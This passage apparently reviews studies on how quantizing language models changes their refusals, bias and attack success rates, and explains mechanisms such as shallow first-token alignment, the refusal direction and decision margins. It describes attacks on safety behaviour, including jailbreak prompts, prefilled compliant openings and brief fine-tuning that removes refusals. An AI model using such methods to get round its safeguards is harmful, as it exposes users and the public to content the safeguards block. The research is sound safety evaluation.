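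The open-ended test used writing prompts that left room for a stereotype. Two models scored the answers. Qwen3-8B is from the same family as the tested model, and Claude Sonnet 5 was an independent judge. CEB, a second collection of prompts, served as a check.

| Stereotyped or biased answers | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-language test, independent judge | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
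| Eight-language test, Qwen judge | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| CEB, independent judge | 13.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% |
| CEB, Qwen judge | 3.5% | 21.9% | 24.9% |

The one-in-four figure shows that a model can pass tests of refusal and multiple-choice bias and still write stereotypes when a prompt leaves room for them. It is not evidence that quantization caused the stereotypes. The rate hardly changes between 4 bits and 1 bit, and the independent judge's scores cover only models at 4 bits and below, so the unquantized model may write stereotypes just as often. Ferrara acknowledges that any rise with compression is provisional, but also describes quantized models as "measurably more biased".

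CEB gives better evidence of an effect. Both judges found a clear rise from 4 bits to 2 bits, with about 960 answers per level. The 1-bit build comes from a separately made version of the model, so the last column is a weaker comparison. In a smaller test of five model families, no change between 8 and 2 bits was larger than its margin of error.

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues report effects in different directions across 13 benchmarks. Quantization could reduce toxic language and had no significant effect on sentiment. Ferrara reports that stereotyping rose slightly under aggressive quantization. Researchers who measured only toxicity would have concluded that quantization made the models safer.

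### Refusals that hardly changed

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that ordinary quantization does little harm to refusals. The study covers nine models from six families, each run at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and at six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies, or roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature.

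At 4 bits, the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where it nearly doubled, from 18.5% to 36.0%. This model also had the weakest safety at 16 bits. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training, which is a fair reading of the results for most of the models.

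Higher temperature made individual decisions much less stable. For vulnerable models, the decision flip rate reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, although average attack success changed only modestly. The effects of quantization and high temperature mostly did not compound.

Beam, the largest model in any of these studies, has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the 16-bit original with 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (NVFP4) copies.

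| | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| Average change on 22 benchmarks (points) | | +0.03 | −0.45 |

The 4-bit copy scored lower than the original on 16 benchmarks and higher on 4. If quantization had no effect, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time, so the copy probably lost a little quality. Its refusal rate fell by just 0.4 points, and over-refusal didn't increase in either copy.

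Reflection AI tested its own model and combined all types of harm into one figure per format, so losses in one area could have cancelled gains in another. It also quantized with unusual care, leaving the attention layers and several other parts of the 4-bit copy at 16 bits, though the copy still averages about 4.7 bits per weight. Its sample text was 32.8 million tokens in Beam's own chat format, whereas Twagirayezu and Mitra used 128 passages of WikiText.

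### A failure that a quality check catches

Al Hakim and colleagues compared five quantization methods on three models. One of the 15 builds, Gemma 7B under SmoothQuant, consistently wrote invalid or irrelevant replies, probably because a few extreme activations made its 8-bit scales far too coarse. Its accuracy on SafetyBench fell from 66.6% to 35.8%.

This build writes nonsense, which gives no one useful instructions, so its attack success rates reflect the classifiers' behavior more than actual danger. Attack success rose from 5.4% to 100% on one set of harmful prompts and from 9.3% to 100% on another. On a third set, where the judge could label a reply as invalid, the share of safe replies fell to zero in all three languages.

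The build would have failed any reasonable accuracy limit, and anyone who read a few of its replies would have rejected it, so it shouldn't count as evidence of hidden safety loss. Al Hakim and colleagues left it out of their later analysis. The choice of check still matters, because the build's combined score was only one point below the original's (65.8 compared with 66.8) on StereoSet, a bias test that compares the probabilities of different continuations and needs no generated text.

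### What could explain the disagreement

#### Method and bit width

The studies largely agree that 8-bit builds usually stay close to the original. Below 4 bits, most find some damage, although Ferrara's 27-billion-parameter model kept its refusals. They disagree mainly about 4 bits, where the choice of method seems to matter. The table shows how the share of safe replies changed, in points, when Al Hakim and colleagues gave 4-bit builds the same harmful prompts in three languages.

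| Model | Method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Gemma 7B | AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 7B | GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |

GPTQ did worse than AWQ in all nine comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. It also did worse on both models that von Rad and colleagues tested. Prasad and Pal, who found little loss, used only AWQ at 4 bits, while Twagirayezu and Mitra used only GPTQ. The difference in method could explain a good part of why the two studies disagree. Quantizing Prasad and Pal's nine models to 4 bits with GPTQ would test this directly.

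Two GPTQ builds of the same model can also differ. Al Hakim and colleagues' build of Llama 3.1 8B lost 41.8 points on SafetyBench, whereas von Rad and colleagues' build kept 99.9% of its score on knowledge tests. The sample text is one possible cause. When Twagirayezu and Mitra replaced WikiText with medical exam questions, Llama's MedQA accuracy dropped from 53.1% to 26.9%, but they didn't test refusal in that build. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that harmless sample text still causes some safety loss and that harmful samples can make it far worse.

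#### Model size

Small models seem more fragile. The model that Prasad and Pal singled out has 3 billion parameters, and Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest in Rath and Maliakkal's study, developed the most new biases at 3 bits. Refusals held up in the models with 27 and 501 billion parameters. But these models also differ in training, quantization method and test prompts. SmolLM3 was both small and already weak on safety at 16 bits, and either could explain its loss.

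A fair test of the effect of model size would quantize several sizes of one model family in the same way and give them the same harmful requests. Von Rad and colleagues compared models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, but measured reasoning and perplexity rather than refusal.

#### Prompts and languages

The same quantized model can look safe or unsafe depending on the questions. In Kharinaev and colleagues' study, quantizing Llama with AWQ lowered its share of safe replies by only 0.6 points on XSafety, an existing set of safety questions, but by 3.6 points on the 1,067 harder questions selected from it. A model refuses an obviously criminal request by a wide margin, so easy prompts may show no change even when borderline ones would.

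Safety loss also varies by language. In the table above, 4-bit quantization barely reduces safe replies from Qwen and Gemma in English, but reduces them more in Korean and Arabic. Part of this loss may reflect poorer Korean or Arabic rather than more harmful replies, because invalid replies don't count as safe either.

Two studies could also reach opposite conclusions because they use different jailbreaks. Al Hakim and colleagues describe an earlier study by Belkhiter and colleagues in which quantized models resisted attacks borrowed from other models better than the originals did, but were more vulnerable to direct attacks.

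#### Scorers and random variation

Ferrara's two judges rated 4.2% and 23.8% of the same replies from a 4-bit model as stereotyped. That gap is larger than most of the effects in these studies, so comparing absolute rates from a keyword list, a classifier and a panel of judge models is of very little use.

Safety results also vary between repeated runs of the same model. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, a model refused in some runs and complied in others. The four models included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which several of the quantization studies also use.

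Average rates are steadier than individual decisions. When *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization: Diagnosis and Mitigation* (2026) repeated its test of four models with random sampling, the rate of changed refusals moved by no more than 4.7 points. That variation is too small to explain a loss of 15 points, but it could explain a loss of 2 or 3, which is the size of many of the 4-bit changes in English.

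#### Runtime

Twagirayezu and Mitra ran both the original and the quantized models through Transformers and applied each model's own chat template if it had one. Rath and Maliakkal ran everything in MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework. Their results still include safety losses, even though neither study has the mismatch between Ollama and Transformers in Kadadekar's comparison.

Refusal fell less in the clinical study, however. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate dropped 6.6 points under GPTQ, whereas every AWQ and GPTQ build of a Qwen model in Kadadekar's study lost at least 14 points. The change of runtime may have exaggerated a real effect in Kadadekar's study, but the two studies also used different prompts and phrase lists.

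### Protecting safety during quantization

Some researchers have tried to prevent the loss instead of only measuring it. Al Hakim and colleagues keep the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and quantize the others to 4 bits with AWQ. They give each weight θ a score,

safety score(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β × I_general(θ),

where I measures how strongly the model's error on a set of examples reacts to a small change in that weight. The examples for I_safe come from AdvBench, and those for I_general are ordinary instructions. The number β, which they set to 1, controls how much a weight's general importance counts against it. They add a similar score for fairness and protect the 60% of weights with the highest totals. The table shows the share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B.

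| Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

Leaving weights unchanged should at best restore the original model's behaviour, so it doesn't explain why safe replies in Korean rose from 15% to 66%. The protected build may refuse more requests of every kind. Testing it with harmless requests in the same languages would show whether it does.

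The method also loses much of the memory saving. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, more than in an 8-bit build. The 8-bit builds in the same study mostly stayed close to the original without protection. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. That version had an attack success rate of 6.7% on one set of harmful prompts, compared with 9.7% for the original, but it lost 2.7 points on SafetyBench.

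*Q-resafe* describes a repair method that builds training examples with guidance from the original model, then uses them to adjust only the quantized weights that matter most for safety. Al Hakim and colleagues compared its rule for choosing those weights with their own. Each rule did better on a different set of harmful prompts, mostly by one or two points. They tested only the selection rule, so the comparison doesn't show which complete method works better.

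## Why refusal can change while text scores do not

The simplest reason is that text scores usually come from ordinary tasks, so a change confined to harmful requests does not affect the average. Adding a few harmful requests to the quality test would hardly help. In a test of 250 prompts where each harmful one has a refusal as its reference text, each lost refusal lowers the average by only 1/250 of the points lost on that prompt.

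| Harmful prompts | Refusals lost | Points lost on each | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 10 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 10 | 1.0 |

An answer can lose 50 points on ROUGE-L, while a loss of 10 is more realistic for BERTScore. In the second row, the model no longer refuses anything, yet the average falls by only 0.2 points, a tenth of a 2-point tolerance. A gain of about 0.2 points on each of the other 245 answers would offset that drop.

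This arithmetic explains how a quality check can miss lost refusals, but not why rounding would change refusal more than other behaviour when it alters the weights behind both.

### The first few tokens of a reply

One possible explanation is that refusal depends heavily on how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

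The researchers then took the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and started their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Even a model without safety training tends to finish a refusal that has already begun, because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text.

Safety training seems to rely on this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the chat models with their base versions on harmful answers and found that the KL divergence between them was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Training had mostly changed how the models begin a reply, so if a reply starts by complying, there is much less to stop the model from continuing.

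A little training can also undo refusal. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens of its replies changed most. Unlike rounding, though, that training was designed to remove refusals.

An answer about a leaking valve can begin in dozens of acceptable ways, so a different first word rarely matters. In a refusal, a different first word can change the whole response. A small error could therefore plausibly disturb refusals more than ordinary answers, but only if another opening was nearly as probable. If the model gives "I cannot" a probability of 0.999, a small error is unlikely to change the opening.

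Training can also make refusals less dependent on the opening of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a way of ordering training examples that suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training does. Quantizing models trained each way would be a good test of whether shallow training makes refusals fragile.

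### A direction that survives rounding

Another explanation concerns the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

If the activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (2, 0), and the first number would track whether the model treats a prompt as harmful. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the difference still gives one direction. Chat models stopped refusing many harmful requests when the researchers removed the component along this direction from the activations, and refused harmless requests when they added it.

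Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although the kinds share a common core.

Quantization barely turns this direction, though a larger turn could weaken refusal without doing much to summaries or code. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) recomputed the direction in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B after quantizing them with AWQ and with an 8-bit method. The cosine similarity to the original direction was between 0.990 and 0.996, compared with 0.337 to 0.902 in pruned copies.

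They infer that quantized models preserve the safety of the original, but report attack success rates only for the original and pruned models. Their figures for pruned Llama 2 also suggest that the angle is a poor guide to behaviour.

| Llama 2 7B | Similarity to original direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 16% |
| Pruned with Wanda, safety examples | 0.351 | 17% |
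| Pruned with Wanda, general examples | 0.539 | 17% |
| Pruned by weight size | 0.337 | 60% |

The first and last pruned copies have almost the same similarity scores, but one behaves much like the original on these requests and the other answers most of them.

Kadadekar found the opposite pattern, in which some quantized models kept the direction but refused less often. The similarity was above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those whose measured refusal rate fell by more than 60 points.

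Cosine similarity can miss a change because it compares only the angle. In the two-number example, suppose quantization lowers the first number by 1 for every prompt. The averages become (2, 1) and (0, 1), and their difference is still (2, 0). The similarity is therefore 1, although every harmful prompt is now closer to where the harmless ones were.

#### Neurons that absorb more error

Kadadekar also looked at individual neurons, the units within a layer. He called a neuron safety-associated if it was among the 5% in its layer whose activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a difference too consistent to be chance. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, which describes the probes in more detail, found this excess error in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

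The excess appears in every build, so it doesn't identify the ones that lose refusals while quality holds up. It also may not be specific to safety. Neurons that react strongly to one contrast may have larger weights, which lead to larger rounding errors. Repeating the measurement with neurons that distinguish, for example, cooking questions from history questions would show whether the excess is specific to safety.

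The other probes did no better. Changes in first-token entropy didn't separate the dangerous builds from the rest (p = 0.61), but entropy can miss a shift from refusal to compliance because it stays the same if "I" and "Sure" swap probabilities.

Chimeraforge reports that models with a shorter difference vector r were more likely to have dangerous builds (p = 0.036). The length was 4.7 for Llama 3.2 1B and 60.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. However, Phi-2 had the longest of the four reported lengths, 72.3, and the refusal rate of its GPTQ build, measured by phrase matching, fell by 55 points. Activations also differ in scale between models, so the raw lengths aren't directly comparable.

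The probes may also have failed because the runtime changed in Kadadekar's comparison. If that change caused some of the refusal losses, measuring the weights could not have explained those losses.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, links refusal to rounding more clearly. It studies the KV cache and attributes the collapse of refusals to overlap between the channels that carry refusal and unusually large activations. Large activations make the scale coarser, as large weights do. Whether the same overlap matters when only the weights are quantized remains to be tested.

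### An experiment with artificial weight errors

Rounding shifts billions of weights slightly, and perhaps any disturbance of that size would change refusal in the same way. Kaya (2026) tested this in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* with Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main builds all came from the 16-bit originals and ran in the same software, so the mismatch in Kadadekar's comparison doesn't arise. The default 4-bit format averaged 4.5 bits per weight.

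Kaya ran two main tests. In the free test, the models responded to 400 jailbreak prompts that Kaya had held back from earlier trials. In the other, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests, each with the opening of a compliant reply, and checked whether they continued it. A judge model classified whether each reply complied with the prompt. Kaya fixed the main tests and their decision rules before collecting the corresponding data.

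#### The 8-bit control

Kaya first measured how much the labels change when quantization does almost no damage. The table covers the test with a supplied opening.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit: replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| 8-bit: labels changed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| 8-bit: change in compliance (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit: labels changed | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
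| 4-bit: change in compliance (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

Rerunning the original Qwen2.5 and Llama on 100 prompts gave exactly the same text, so the runtime didn't cause the 8-bit changes in those two models. These changes nearly cancelled out, and none of the three net changes in compliance was distinguishable from zero. The most striking case is the 4-bit Llama, where 52 replies became harmful and 52 stopped being harmful.

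Labels therefore flip in safety tests as they do in accuracy tests, and a flip doesn't show that a build has become less safe. With random sampling, labels differed between two runs of the original Llama on 18.9% of the prompts, about the same share as between the original and the 4-bit build.

#### Two changes in opposite directions

In the free test, Llama complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). Only the 16-bit original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit build complied on 13. The 8-bit build differed from the original by 1.3 points, which could be chance.

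However, the 4-bit Llama isn't better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2% on 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but barely changed on plainly worded safe requests. This suggests that Llama became more likely to refuse because of a request's style rather than its content, though the jailbreak-style comparison was exploratory and the sample was small.

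Qwen2.5 changed in the other test: with the opening supplied, it continued into harmful content on 24.2% of the requests at 4 bits, up from 18.0%. Kaya also labelled a sample of replies by hand without knowing which build had produced them. By those labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge's increase was smaller largely because most replies hit a limit of 128 tokens, and the judge often didn't count a reply that was cut off just as it began to comply. The direction of the change looks solid, but its size is uncertain, and Kaya was the only human labeller.

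Early results can overstate changes in refusal. In a trial with 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often. On the 400 held-back prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* also reports changes in both directions on 250 safe prompts. At 4 bits, over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B but fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average over all the models only went from 18.6% to 19.1%, so it does not show these changes.

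These results only partly fit the first-token explanation. Llama's change disappeared when Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening on the jailbreak prompts, so it seems to depend on how Llama's response begins. But Qwen2.5's change appeared when the opening was already in place, so rounding also affected what the model wrote afterwards.

#### Shuffled, random, reversed and scaled errors

The rounding error E is the difference between the rounded weights and the original weights W. Kaya built 16-bit models with other errors in place of E. Four of the weights from the earlier rounding example show how this works.

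| Original | Real error | Reversed | Half | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.215 | 0.27 |
| −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The shuffled version assigns the same four errors (−0.03, −0.04, +0.04 and +0.02) to different weights. Kaya also replaced E with random noise of the same overall size. If refusal depended only on the size of the error, the real, reversed, shuffled and random errors should all affect it similarly.

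| Weight error | Qwen2.5, supplied opening | Llama, free test |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error in a 16-bit model | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six shuffled and random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

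All figures are changes in compliance, in points. The shuffled and random errors had an average effect close to zero, while the effect of the real error grew almost in proportion to the error's size. Reversing the error reversed the direction of the estimated change, although neither reversed build differed significantly from the original by itself. Kaya concludes that each change depends on the specific rounding error, not just its size.

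That conclusion is well supported, but random errors can also change compliance. One random version raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, and two shuffled versions lowered it by 6.0 and 7.3. The standard deviation of the six results is about 5 points, so the real build is less than two standard deviations from their average. Another random error might well have as large an effect as the real build. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shown a change, which favours unusually large effects.

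The scaling result shows that the change comes from the weights rather than from noisy labels. It doesn't show that rounding is special either, because a random error might produce the same steady increase. Doubling the random error that moved Llama by 6.5 points would be an easy way to test this.

In both cases, each build has its own pattern of errors, so two 4-bit builds of the same model can change refusal differently, and an average over many builds is a poor guide to any one of them. These differences between builds could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, including Kadadekar's and Prasad and Pal's.

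#### What failed to predict the change

Kaya measured each build's quality by the probability it assigned to the original model's answers to 200 harmless prompts. The table shows the results converted to increases in perplexity.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5 perplexity | Qwen2.5 compliance | Llama perplexity | Llama compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0% | +0.7 | 0% | −1.3 |
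| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | | −1.2 | | +2.5 |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | +11% | +4.1 | | |
| Mixed 4-bit and 6-bit | 4.77 | +12% | +8.0 | | |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +15% | +6.2 | +3.9% | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +8% | +4.8 | +3.3% | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | | | +4.4% | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 (4-bit floating point) | 4.25 | +30% | −0.7 | +7.1% | −16.0 |

The compliance results for Qwen2.5 come from the test with a supplied opening, and those for Llama come from the free test. Q4_K_M ran in llama.cpp, so Kaya compared it with the original model in that runtime and doesn't give a comparable perplexity. Kaya excluded the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5 because it was badly broken.

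For Qwen2.5, the build with the greatest loss of quality showed no increase in compliance. Two builds with 5 bits per weight gave different results, and so did three Llama builds with 4.5 bits. Among the Llama builds, higher perplexity mostly goes with lower compliance. But AWQ and the default format differ by less than a percentage point in perplexity and by 11 points in compliance.

The build with half of Llama's rounding error is the strongest evidence against relying on perplexity. Its perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, which an ordinary check would probably miss, yet the share of prompts it complied with fell by 5.8 points. However, no quantizer makes such a build. Kaya also ran no benchmark and did not compute ROUGE-L or BERTScore, so applying the result to those scores is an inference, though a reasonable one, since they too would come from answers to harmless prompts.

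Activations didn't predict the change either. Kaya measured how far each model's state had moved along the refusal direction as it began to generate, which avoids the weakness of comparing only angles. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 moved 0.80 units away from refusal, as expected. But its MXFP4 build moved 0.61 units away from refusal without complying more often, and in the free test the default 4-bit build moved 1.42 units with no significant change in behaviour.

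Llama's 4-bit build moved slightly towards refusal, by 0.13 units. Across 14 Llama builds, movement along the refusal direction was moderately correlated with behaviour (−0.54, p = 0.047). But the build with double the error, which refused most often, moved away from refusal. Rounding evidently disturbs the part of the activations involved in refusal, but we can't tell from the size of that movement whether a particular build will refuse more or less.

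### Refusals held by a narrow margin

The narrow gaps in confidence that Dutta and colleagues use to explain flipped answers may also explain changed refusals. Let m be the margin by which a model favours refusing over complying, and suppose quantization adds an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. If the error follows a bell curve, the probability that a refusal flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ),

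where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A refusal with a margin of one σ flips 16% of the time, one with two σ flips 2.3% of the time, and one with three σ flips about once in 740 cases.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 88.9% to 100% of flips occurred where the original margin was below two σ. The formula worked less well for language models acting as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

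Bias tests provide further evidence. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* studied 50 quantized models and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. The researchers also altered the models' certainty through further training and report that this affected how often answers flipped, which is better evidence that uncertainty causes the changes than a correlation would be. Neither study measured refusal.

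Two papers that Kaya summarises come closer. Razan and Shivam (2026) compared real 4-bit errors with random noise, using the margin at the first token. The refusals that flipped were those with the smallest margins in the original model, but the noise model predicted too few flips. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models and argue that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. Shrinking every margin by the same proportion wouldn't flip any decisions by itself, because positive margins would stay positive, but it would make them easier for a further disturbance to flip.

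Ferrara uses margins to explain why quantized models kept refusing openly harmful requests while bias in their open-ended writing got worse. Safety training directly rewards refusing such requests, so their margins should be wide, but nothing comparable discourages stereotypes in open-ended writing. This is a conjecture until someone measures the margins for both kinds of prompt in the same model.

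Margins can explain which decisions are likely to change, but not whether the overall compliance rate will rise or fall. Kaya's Llama stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13 others. Zero-average noise could cause this imbalance if Llama's decisions to comply had narrower margins than its refusals. But then the shuffled and random errors should have lowered compliance too, and on average they hardly did.

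A small shift in one direction, added to the noise, would explain both findings. Suppose a model refuses 100 prompts and complies with another 100, each by a margin of one σ.

| | Noise only | Noise and a push of half a σ towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that become compliance | 16 | 7 |
| Compliance that becomes refusal | 16 | 31 |
| Decisions changed | 32 | 38 |
| Change in compliance rate (points) | 0 | −12 |

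Both columns have a similar number of changed decisions, but only the second has a different compliance rate. The size of the noise would depend mainly on how coarse the rounding is, and the direction of the push on the pattern of errors. Kaya's results are compatible with this account but don't establish it, because Kaya compared complete replies and didn't measure the margin of each decision.
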